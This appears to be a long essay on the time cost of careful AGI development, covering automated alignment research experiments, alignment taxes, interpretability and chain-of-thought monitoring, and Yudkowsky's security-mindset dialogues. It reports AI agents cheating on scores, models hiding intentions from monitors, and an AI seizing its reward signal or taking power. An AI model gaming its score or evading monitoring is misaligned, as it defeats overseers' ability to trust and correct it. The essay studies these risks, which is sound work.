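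The agents had an advantage over Wiles because the proof was already known. A known proof comes as a list of intermediate results, so one agent can assume the first result and work on the last while another is still checking the first. Wiles could not divide his work this way because he didn't know which intermediate results he would need. The agents also had a program that could check every step. Alignment researchers have neither a list of the results they need nor a program that can check whether a system is aligned. If they had the list, much of the work that Soares called serial would become parallel.

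### What the experiments of 2026 measured

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested AI on an actual alignment problem, how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. A small model stands in for people and teaches a larger one. The score is 0 if the larger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

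The best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. This shows that the agents had partly fitted their solution to the small models they worked with. The researchers tested only one idea at the larger scale, with a simple way of scoring it, so the approach may still work on large models.

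The nine copies also provide some evidence on stacking. When they all started from the same instructions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than when Anthropic gave each a different, vague starting point. This is the opposite of the problem Soares had complained about, that human researchers scatter in too many directions.

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip and shared the results with each other. For seven of the faults, the study compared their methods with those of 28 people with experience in AI safety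 research, who had up to eight hours each to devise one. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The 28 people submitted 30 ideas in total and could not revise them, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. On flattery, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score when they could read each other's results, and 17.1% when they couldn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly luck.

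The same researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the Opus model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. In less than three days, a weaker model had done much of the alignment work that the audit measured, although the audit covered only the ten faults.

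Those experiments compare total progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring serial time. It gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. Each trial had a single chip for up to 40 hours. Because the chip could run only one experiment at a time, a model that reaches the human score in half the chip time needs a sequence of experiments half as long.

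The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, out of 24 experts in total, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this figure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If a factor of 2.3 applied to every step of Soares's longest chain, 25 years would become 11. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, the opposite of the work Soares had in mind. They also found that the quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly than their speed in reaching a good answer. Quality relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no acceleration.

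Choosing what to work on is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 77%, even after the team kept just the clearest cases. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed 53% of the time. So there isn't yet a reliable human judgement for AI to copy, which supports Soares's view that the field lacks settled concepts, and the low score is only partly due to weaknesses in the models.

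### Limits on a million researchers

The economist Phil Trammell rejects the assumption, made in most forecasts of automated research, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by some fixed proportion. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. The factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because somebody has to think of an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

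He adds a quantity to the usual models called parallelisation technology, which covers whatever allows people or machines to divide up research, do it simultaneously and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. In simplified form,

effective research = the smaller of research effort and what parallelisation technology can absorb

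Once AI can do research, the supply of effort may grow enormously, and the second quantity becomes the limit. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the rate of growth once without making it keep rising.

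Trammell names two bottlenecks in AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one shorter. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share their records instantly, but copies also share their blind spots. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. This is consistent with what happened when Anthropic's nine agents all started from the same place.

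This is a more general version of Soares's floor, except that research can lower it, though nobody knows how fast. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period to find the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. Running his experiment on both an alignment problem and a capabilities problem would also test Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that capabilities work is easier to divide than alignment work.

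Trammell's limits also apply to corner-cutting projects, and could favour careful ones. Making a more capable model takes large training runs that last for months, and Leike argued in 2023 that automated researchers could use those months for alignment. Theoretical work needs little computing power, so if AI can do it at all, AI might speed it up more than the training runs. Chen and colleagues fear that experimental alignment work will progress more slowly than capabilities work, where feedback comes sooner. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour, but the more serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably.

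### Faster rivals and unchecked results

An AI that can do alignment research can also do capabilities research. Leike accepted this, but told Filan that alignment would gain more if both fields benefited equally, because alignment is the smaller field. That is true if each field receives the same number of automated researchers, but if AI multiplies each field's output by the same factor, their ratio doesn't change. Companies will decide which happens by how they divide their computing power, and a company that cuts corners would give very little of it to alignment.

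Suppose AI makes every step of both projects ten times as fast. A careful project that would have finished two years after its rival now finishes about ten weeks after it. The rival still finishes first if they start together, but the careful project needs a much shorter lead. But work that people insist on doing themselves, such as deciding whether the evidence of safety is good enough, doesn't get faster, so it makes up a growing share of the delay as AI speeds up the rest.

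In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect that people will find this part very hard. Their argument does not assume that the AI is trying to deceive anyone. The research is meant to produce an overall judgement of how likely the next system is to be safe. Researchers can't test this directly, because that would mean putting a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm. They have to infer it from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and examinations of the model's internal workings, and people are not reliably good at such inferences.

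AI makes the problem worse in several ways. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name from which the model being tested could work out that it is in a test. And because many agents share the same training, a hundred studies that agree may be much weaker evidence than a hundred independent studies. Other sciences recover from such errors when later experiments fail, but in alignment an error might be discovered only after a company has released the system. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that AI has to do this kind of research well the first time.

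Leike answers that judging research is easier than producing it, and that alignment researchers will be able to follow the work of an AI at their own level because it is in their own field. They can also ask the AI to replicate its most important results many times. Repetition would expose results due to chance, but it would do much less to catch a mistake that every copy of the model makes. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* argued that human science corrects itself largely because separate groups make different mistakes.

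The experiments show that people can still catch cheating when there is a clear score to cheat on. One of Anthropic's agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to ignore its teacher and choose that answer. The researchers disqualified the entry. In the later study, AI monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported, but those agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

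Anthropic suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from thinking of ideas to evaluating them. A careful project would then spend its extra time reading, replicating and arguing about results that its AI had produced in days. It could hire more people to review the separate studies, but someone would still have to combine the findings, and could not finish until the last important finding was available.

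## Is the cost one of time, performance or restricted design?

Yudkowsky's 50% is a difference in when two projects finish. Many of the figures people compare it with measure differences between finished systems, such as the points a model loses on a test after safety training. One method may take years to develop without making the system less capable, while another may be ready at once but make the system ten times as expensive to run.

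Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only been trained to predict text, into one aligned well enough to release.

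Test scores are an awkward measure of lost performance, because it is hard to say what two points on a reading test are worth. Leike suggested pricing the loss in computing power instead. If the aligned model needs *T*% more computation to do as well as the unaligned one, the tax is *T*%. One way to spend extra computation is to have the model write several answers and keep the best. If it always has to write two, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it writes 1.3 answers per task on average, so the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, but that includes the first answer, which the unaligned model has to write as well.)

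His example of the other two taxes was InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that developing it cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of this work doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the same effort on a model ten times as expensive would add 0.5% to 2% to the cost. However, he expected companies to put larger teams on larger models.

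Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months because the steps had to happen in order. OpenAI collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, went through the stages of RLHF and had people evaluate the result. By 2022 OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to produce a fairly good model in three months.

InstructGPT also shows that the performance tax and the time tax can be very different. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By that measure, alignment had a large negative performance tax, although the work took nine months.

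### Other ways of dividing the cost

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) divides the competitiveness of an aligned system into performance, cost and date. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, used two categories in a survey of alignment proposals the same year. He called a proposal training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing its entire lead, and performance-competitive if the finished system could compete with others.

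| Disadvantage of the aligned system | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is less capable | performance tax | performance | performance |
| It costs more to build | development tax | cost | training |
| It arrives later | time-to-deployment tax | date | training |

Hubinger's training competitiveness is closest to MIRI's concern because he defined it in terms of a lead. But it combines money and time, and a project with plenty of money but no lead would want to consider them separately.

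### An equally good model, a year late

Suppose two companies build the same model with the same ideas and the same chips. One cuts corners and finishes in two years. The careful one stops whenever its model does something unexpected, waits until its staff understand why, and finishes in three. The two models get the same scores and cost the same to run, so the performance tax is zero.

If nine-tenths of the budget goes on computing power and the rest on staff, and the chips do other work during the stops, the extra year of wages adds 5% to the bill. Leike's time-to-deployment tax is also zero if all the stops came before the end of pretraining, because he counts only the time after it. The careful company is still a year late, which is exactly the 50% delay in Yudkowsky's proposition, even though these figures alone make alignment look nearly free.

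How much the year matters depends on the kind of competition. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI to reach a certain level improves so quickly that its owners gain control of the future. A rival system that takes 100 days longer to build loses, even if it is twice as capable and half the price. In another, billions of AGIs take several decades to take over the world's economy, and no single group has most of the power. Being late then hardly matters, but a small difference in running costs might, because cheaper designs have time to displace more expensive ones. MIRI was worried about something closer to the first case.

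How much a performance tax matters also depends on what the AI is used for. Leike thought that even 10% might be too much for a company selling access to a language model, since customers can easily switch, but that an AI doing alignment research could bear a far higher tax. If its work would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%. The low starting cost would not help for long if each generation of models had a higher tax than the last, because the taxes would compound.

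Extra computation can be translated into lost time. Assume, for illustration, that better chips and methods halve the computing bill for any given ability every year. A developer that needs *k* times as much computation as its rival, on the same budget, then reaches each level of ability later by

delay = log₂ *k* years

On this assumption, a 10% performance tax delays a project by about seven weeks and a 100% tax delays it by a year. A richer developer can avoid the delay by buying more chips. It can't use chips to avoid a year spent working out why a model misbehaved, except to the extent that AI can do that work.

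### Restricting the design

Leike's pipeline starts with an existing model. MIRI wanted to restrict developers earlier, when they choose what kind of system to build. In its December 2017 post, MIRI wrote that developers should be able to account for all the computation that does AGI-level work, including which problem each part of the system is solving and why the parts are safe together. They should also state and check every assumption behind that account, and make only changes that leave them able to give such an account. Developers who followed these rules would not be able to let the system rewrite itself freely, as Yudkowsky's corner-cutting project could.

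MIRI's other restriction was on capabilities. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its capabilities to the minimum. The system should still work, or fail safely, if it turns out much more intelligent than its developers intended. Some readers had misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible.

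A reader asked Bensinger whether developers could instead build a system with a known flaw and run it only at a scale where the flaw wouldn't show. Bensinger thought a project that relied heavily on this would be in a very bad position. He wanted a system that never searches for solutions to problems its developers don't want solved, which is safer than one that searches and fails because it lacks the hardware.

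Another reader doubted that minimal intelligence was possible. By analogy, someone who understands arithmetic can build a machine that adds any two numbers, and there is no useful halfway stage. Current language models give some support to this doubt because they learn many abilities together from the same text, so a developer can't simply choose the few it needs.

A restriction on design eventually leads to a loss of time, money or performance, so it could be counted as one of those. It differs in that the developer has to accept it before anyone knows how large the loss will be, which depends on how good the forbidden designs turn out to be. A project that has spent years on a system nobody understands may also have to start again if it later decides it needs to understand the system. In 2017 nobody could say how large the loss from MIRI's restriction would be, but researchers have since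 measured the losses from some weaker restrictions.

### The price of a network people can follow

Neural networks are hard to explain partly because each unit is connected to so many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which most of the weights (the strengths of these connections) had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

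Some circuits were small enough for a person to follow. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It detects the opening mark, records which kind it is and copies that kind to the end. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is a small example of what MIRI wanted, an explanation good enough to predict a failure that nobody had seen.

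The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable ability. That is a performance tax of at least 9,900%, or a delay of six and a half to ten years if the price of computation halves every year. Better software would reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to get close to the efficiency of dense ones, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

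No competitor would accept that penalty to replace dense models, and switching wouldn't provide what MIRI asked for anyway. Each circuit took a researcher about a day and explained one narrow behaviour. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, but it too studied small models.

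Gao and colleagues suggest a less demanding use for the method. A company could keep its dense model and train a sparse one alongside it on a narrow subject, such as deception, with "bridges" that translate between the two. The company would learn something about the faster dense model without having to give it up, so it would be much easier to persuade a company in a race to do this.

### The price of readable reasoning

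A less burdensome restriction concerns the notes that language models write while they work on a problem, known as the chain of thought. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next token (a word or part of a word), so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back in. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares these notes to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem. People and other AIs can also read the notes and look for signs of misbehaviour.

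Developers can make a model's reasoning notes unreliable by training on them, because the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not optimising the notes strongly, even when doing so would improve the model. A competitor has a selfish reason to accept this tax, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a bad product and readable notes help the company catch the cheating.

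A design that needs less written reasoning is harder to resist. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, only the chosen token goes from the top layer back to the bottom. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, also send back the top layer's hidden results, which adds less than 1% to the computation for each token. Their 1-billion-parameter models matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning.

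A developer that refuses this design would therefore need up to 50% more training text to get the same result. The difference in computation is smaller, because training the new design involves processing some of the text more than once. In one mix that worked, 75% of the batches needed one pass, 22% two and 3% three, an average of 1.28. Dividing 1.5 by 1.28 gives 1.17, so a developer that refuses would need roughly 17% more training computation, which is a delay of just under three months under the halving assumption. The ratio could be quite different for models hundreds of times larger.

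Restricting a model's design sometimes makes it slower. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tested a method of hidden reasoning on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. On general reasoning questions, the method was nearly as accurate as written reasoning and significantly faster. A developer that insisted on written reasoning in this case would get slightly better accuracy, but its users would wait longer.

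In September 2026 OpenAI had to choose in public between better performance and a more restricted design. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique called looping improved the new model's performance but would reveal less of its thinking. A looped model runs a token through the same layers several times before it writes the next one. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique's use. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

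So OpenAI used the design but did not use it fully. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) discusses how long that might last. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worried that OpenAI might easily be able to increase the number of loops. The post quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters, though looping also takes more computation. Adding more loops may not be worthwhile. Researchers have trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with an average of 32 loops, but the largest looped model in the published research, with 20 billion parameters, used two.

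Refusing new designs may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI alignment researcher, attributed this to the models' greater intelligence, not their architecture, according to Gizmodo. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, pointed out that an ordinary model also does more of its work unseen as it gets larger. If they are right, developers must also make other sacrifices for readability. OpenAI added monitoring for whenever outside users' copies of Astra use tools, which it said takes a significant amount of computation.

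Competitors would accept a restriction more easily if they could see whether others were keeping to it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the longest sequence of steps that a model can compute without putting its results into tokens whose meaning it learned from human-made text or similar material. Companies could calculate this depth from the design and training plan before training. Among models with published weights, the depth has grown slowly, mostly with the number of layers, but a design like Wang and colleagues' could increase it enormously.

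The measure doesn't account for ordinary later training, so it could miss some losses of readability. But it wouldn't rule out every new design. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that DiffusionGemma, which doesn't write its tokens strictly one after another, keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning.

An overhead of 17% to 50% is low enough for a competitor to consider, though it is above the 10% that Leike thought might lose customers. Companies that rely on readable reasoning to supervise their own models have some reason to accept it, and more reason if their rivals publish the same measurements. But they would get much less than MIRI wanted, because the notes record only what the model wrote, which may leave out whatever mattered most, and don't explain the computation that produced them.

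### Why a small performance tax can still mean a long delay

All these figures are for methods that already exist. They measure how much more computation a developer needs to use a method, but not the time needed to discover it and gather enough evidence to trust it. Leike's figures do measure time, but the improvement from nine months to three came from repeating a known procedure. He warned that the same techniques would stop working on models that could do tasks people struggle to evaluate, and that developers were still building the tools to replace them.

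To refute Yudkowsky's claim about time, one would have to show that a careful project can build and check an aligned AGI by about the same date as a corner-cutting project can build an unaligned one. A low performance tax doesn't show this. Suppose researchers find an alignment technique that adds only 1% to the computing bill. If the bill halves every year, the extra 1% would delay a careful project by about five days. But if researchers didn't finish testing the technique until two years after the rival's system was ready, the project would be about two years and five days behind.

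## What is security mindset, and can it be added late?

Testing an alignment technique takes time partly because developers must decide what would count as good evidence that a system is safe. Yudkowsky thought few people were good at this. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the first of two dialogues he published in November 2017, the security expert Coral divides the skill into two parts. The first, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks, however strange, and blocking each one. The second, harder part is looking for mistakes in one's own reasons for thinking a system safe, and redesigning it so that its safety rests on fewer assumptions.

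Random testing does little to reveal what a determined attacker could find. Suppose a program accepts one-kilobyte inputs, of which there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A tester trying a billion random inputs a second would need about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program might work one out directly. Coral adds that any process that searches hard for particular results, malicious or not, can push a system into states its designers never imagined.

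### The password example

A computer has to store something to check passwords against. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the password file, and hides it in a protected part of the disk. This works only if nobody can read that part. The protective code may have bugs, since the computer seldom uses it, and there may be a way to read the disk that bypasses the code.

Next, the programmer encrypts the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so the key must be on the machine, where a thief may find it. The programmer could encrypt that key, hide another one elsewhere and repeat this until there are seven keys. Suppose a thief has a one in ten chance of finding each key. If those chances were independent, the thief would find all seven only once in ten million attempts. But a bug that lets the thief read the whole disk exposes every key at once.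 If the chance of such a bug is 1%, adding keys can't reduce the risk below 1%, and the extra code may make the bug more likely.

Someone with security mindset would design the computer so that it never needs to recover the password. For each password, the computer stores only a one-way hash, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that the computer will accept as a password.

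Coral then puts the ordinary precautions back. She still protects the file, in case the hash has a secret weakness. She also adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that a thief can't look up common passwords in a table of hashes prepared in advance.

Finally, she suggests writing down the remaining assumptions in plain factual language, without words like "enough", and asking whether one believes them. Her examples are that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, making it as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses, and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. Fifty coin tosses have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible results, so a trillion guesses would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given password. The trillion-guess limit depends on attackers making one guess per second on each connection, for less than a month, over fewer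 than 300,000 connections, which allows up to about 780 billion guesses.

Writing the assumptions down exposes a gap in Coral's example. Her limits only constrain guesses made through the login page. A thief who has copied the hashes can test guesses on another machine, and at a billion guesses a second could try every possibility in 13 days. She was therefore right to keep protecting the file's secrecy.

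Yudkowsky wanted AGI developers to reason the same way. He once discussed how to stop an AI from doing too much unsupervised thinking if it had a breakthrough overnight, and someone replied that an AI was unlikely to improve that fast. He answered that safety shouldn't depend on that guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. This design works without assuming how fast the AI will improve, though it still assumes that the system measures its own improvement correctly.

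Nobody has an equivalent of the hash for AGI. When Yudkowsky tried to write down his own assumptions, he got as far as saying that training would reach only a certain region of possible networks, and that no network in that region would work out how to kill its programmers. He admitted that this was still not the kind of factual statement Coral wanted.

### Why Yudkowsky thought an adviser would not be enough

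In MIRI's second dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that trade goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. Amber suggests giving him an adviser.

Coral replies that a new kind of secure system needs experienced security professionals with real authority, at least one of them a cofounder. An adviser would have to win an argument every time she wanted something inconvenient, such as leaving network services off by default. The adviser also couldn't add security at the end, because an attacker can exploit any part of the system that accepts outside input or interacts with one that does. The builders have to make all those parts robust and leave out features they can't review, so the couple of days Amber imagines spending on a password lock for a finished operating system wouldn't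 be enough.

Hiring a better leader is difficult too, because people who lack the skill can't easily recognise it. Coral borrows this point from the investor Paul Graham, who observed that people need good taste in design to recognise it in others, and most chief executives lack it. Samsung couldn't just hire another Steve Jobs, because it would end up with someone who was good at impersonating him. Coral expects investors looking for a security expert to make the same mistake. She points to the many well-funded websites that require passwords to mix letters, digits and punctuation. These sites accept "Password1!" but reject a stronger phrase made of ordinary words, and neither their executives nor their investors notice the problem.

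Those websites show that poor security is common, but some of their owners may have decided that break-ins cost less than hiring an expert. There are also ways to judge experts without being one. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* recommends asking what flaws they have found in other people's proposals. A chief executive who could not have found a security hole can still see that somebody has read the company's password file. Judging experts this way is harder in alignment, where a flaw may appear only in a system that nobody has built yet.

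Little evidence shows how rare the skill is or whether people can learn it. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way of thinking that some security professionals believe gives them an advantage. One reader of the dialogues complained that they barely support the claim that many people can't learn the skill, and a defender of Yudkowsky agreed. Coral herself says that someone with ordinary paranoia can do reasonably well on a simple system by looking up standard methods and using parts that professionals have checked. The rarer skill is essential only when there are no standard methods, and Yudkowsky thought AGI was such a case.

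### The logistic success curve

Amber hopes that advice could raise Mr Topaz's chance of building secure drones from 0% to 10%. Coral answers that effort often multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against him are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice multiplies his odds of success by five, the odds against him become 200,000 to 1, and his chance is still practically zero.

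In general, if a project starts with a chance *p* and something multiplies its odds of success by *k*, then

new chance = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

With *k* = 5, the results are:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 |

Starting from odds of a million to one against success, Mr Topaz would have to improve them by a factor of about 111,000 to reach a 10% chance. The arithmetic is correct, but Coral made up the starting odds, and her conclusion depends almost entirely on them. It is reasonable to assume that a few tips would improve the odds only modestly, but not that every change would. If Mr Topaz is the main reason the project will fail, replacing him could improve the odds by a factor of thousands.

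For AGI, the curve implies that extra time does little for a project that is almost certain to fail. If a year's lead improved the odds fivefold, it would add 32 percentage points to a project that started with a 15% chance of success, and almost nothing to one run by Mr Topaz. Coral guesses that haste caused by fear of a competitor could cut Mr Topaz's chances tenfold, which would hardly matter because they are already so low. A tenfold cut in the odds would take the better project from 15% to 1.7%.

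### Is computer security the right comparison?

Arbital's article accepts that the two fields differ in an important way, because an AI isn't an adversary if everything goes well. It defends the comparison by arguing that a powerful optimiser finds openings its designers missed, whether or not it means any harm. Its main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of a general intelligence that tries to maximise its reward signal. AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would control the reward and use it for training. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. The Anthropic research agent that cheated on its score did something similar on a small scale.

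One commenter accepted that designers should expect a maximiser to maximise well, but thought it far more speculative that ordinary training might produce a malicious superintelligence. The reply was that evolution selected for reproduction and yet produced people with many other goals.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, rejects the comparisons between AI and evolution, rocketry and computer security. He argues that evolution shaped how people learn, whereas training directly shapes what a network values. Doubling the size of a network usually works, but doubling a rocket's fuel tanks makes it explode. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little harm to its performance, but swapping steps in a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it.

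Pope's main point is that training, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. An alignment method that succeeds 99% of the time doesn't get worse like this, so Pope considers it close to a full solution. But if developers used it on 100 systems with independent results, the chance that all 100 turned out well would be only about 37%. Those odds are acceptable if people can contain the failures, but not if even one failure is irreversible.

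Pope agrees that developers would need security mindset against an AI that was already misaligned. A reader replied that they need it earlier, when they choose the training data and the score to optimise, because most choices would produce a misaligned AI. Pope is much more optimistic about ordinary training, and a comparison with passwords can't settle their disagreement about how easily training goes wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, saying that a recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

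Nora Belrose, who wrote the essay "AI is easy to control" with Pope, stresses that developers have a lot of control during training because they can read and change every number in a network, restore it to an earlier state and adjust whatever contributed to a bad answer. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, they can also find mistakes and try again. Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the numbers is very different from understanding them. He thinks researchers can probably work out what happens inside AIs, but that progress is slow and the understanding may come too late.

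Machine learning systems have also faced real attackers. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls the discovery, about a decade earlier, that people could easily make neural networks give wrong answers. He sees a similar problem in models that look aligned in ordinary use but not in the worst case. Pope answers that users cause these failures on purpose, and that the model itself isn't looking for ways to misbehave.

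### Lessons from high-reliability engineering

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that "we'll get there" by adopting the safety practices of other professional fields. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* quotes his demand that AI developers identify hazards, rank them and make the analysis legible. He thought people worried about extinction had rejected such practices, and that this was "one of the dumbest mistakes" smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out the required behaviour and acceptable errors for each use.

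Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, answers him from experience at an engineering firm. Byrnes's colleagues knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They could predict its performance from the tolerances of its components, and they took test measurements that might prove the prediction wrong. Their component for the Parker Solar Probe worked the first time the probe entered the sun's corona, where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

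Byrnes thinks developers can't write this kind of specification for an AGI. In 1994 nobody could have told Jeff Bezos how to run a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees hadn't invented it yet. An AGI that could found such a company would be valuable because it could also work out things nobody yet knows how to do. A long list of prohibitions wouldn't help, because an AI that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes, and one that reliably follows their spirit needs only the rule "Don't do bad things".

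However, he thinks developers need equally strong evidence, because AGIs will at some point have their first real chance to take power, and people can't repeat that test. Gradual progress doesn't reassure him. If a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, a successful test at a tenth of the yield doesn't show that the full bomb is safe. He doesn't know what the right specification would look like, but expects it to describe an AGI's motives more than its actions.

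A reader pointed out that companies already write long specifications for chatbots. Byrnes accepts that language models can be very reliable in familiar conditions, but compares them to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry track and fails in cold rain. Another reader suggested using many AIs to catch each other's failures, as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. That works if the AIs fail independently, but copies of one model tend to fail together, like seven keys stored on the same disk.

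Byrnes and Achiam both want rigorous engineering but disagree about whether existing methods can provide it. Others have begun to examine those methods in detail. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) applies ideas from the oil refining and chemical industries, and Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) draws on aircraft flight control and other critical systems.

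### Which claims survive without the comparison?

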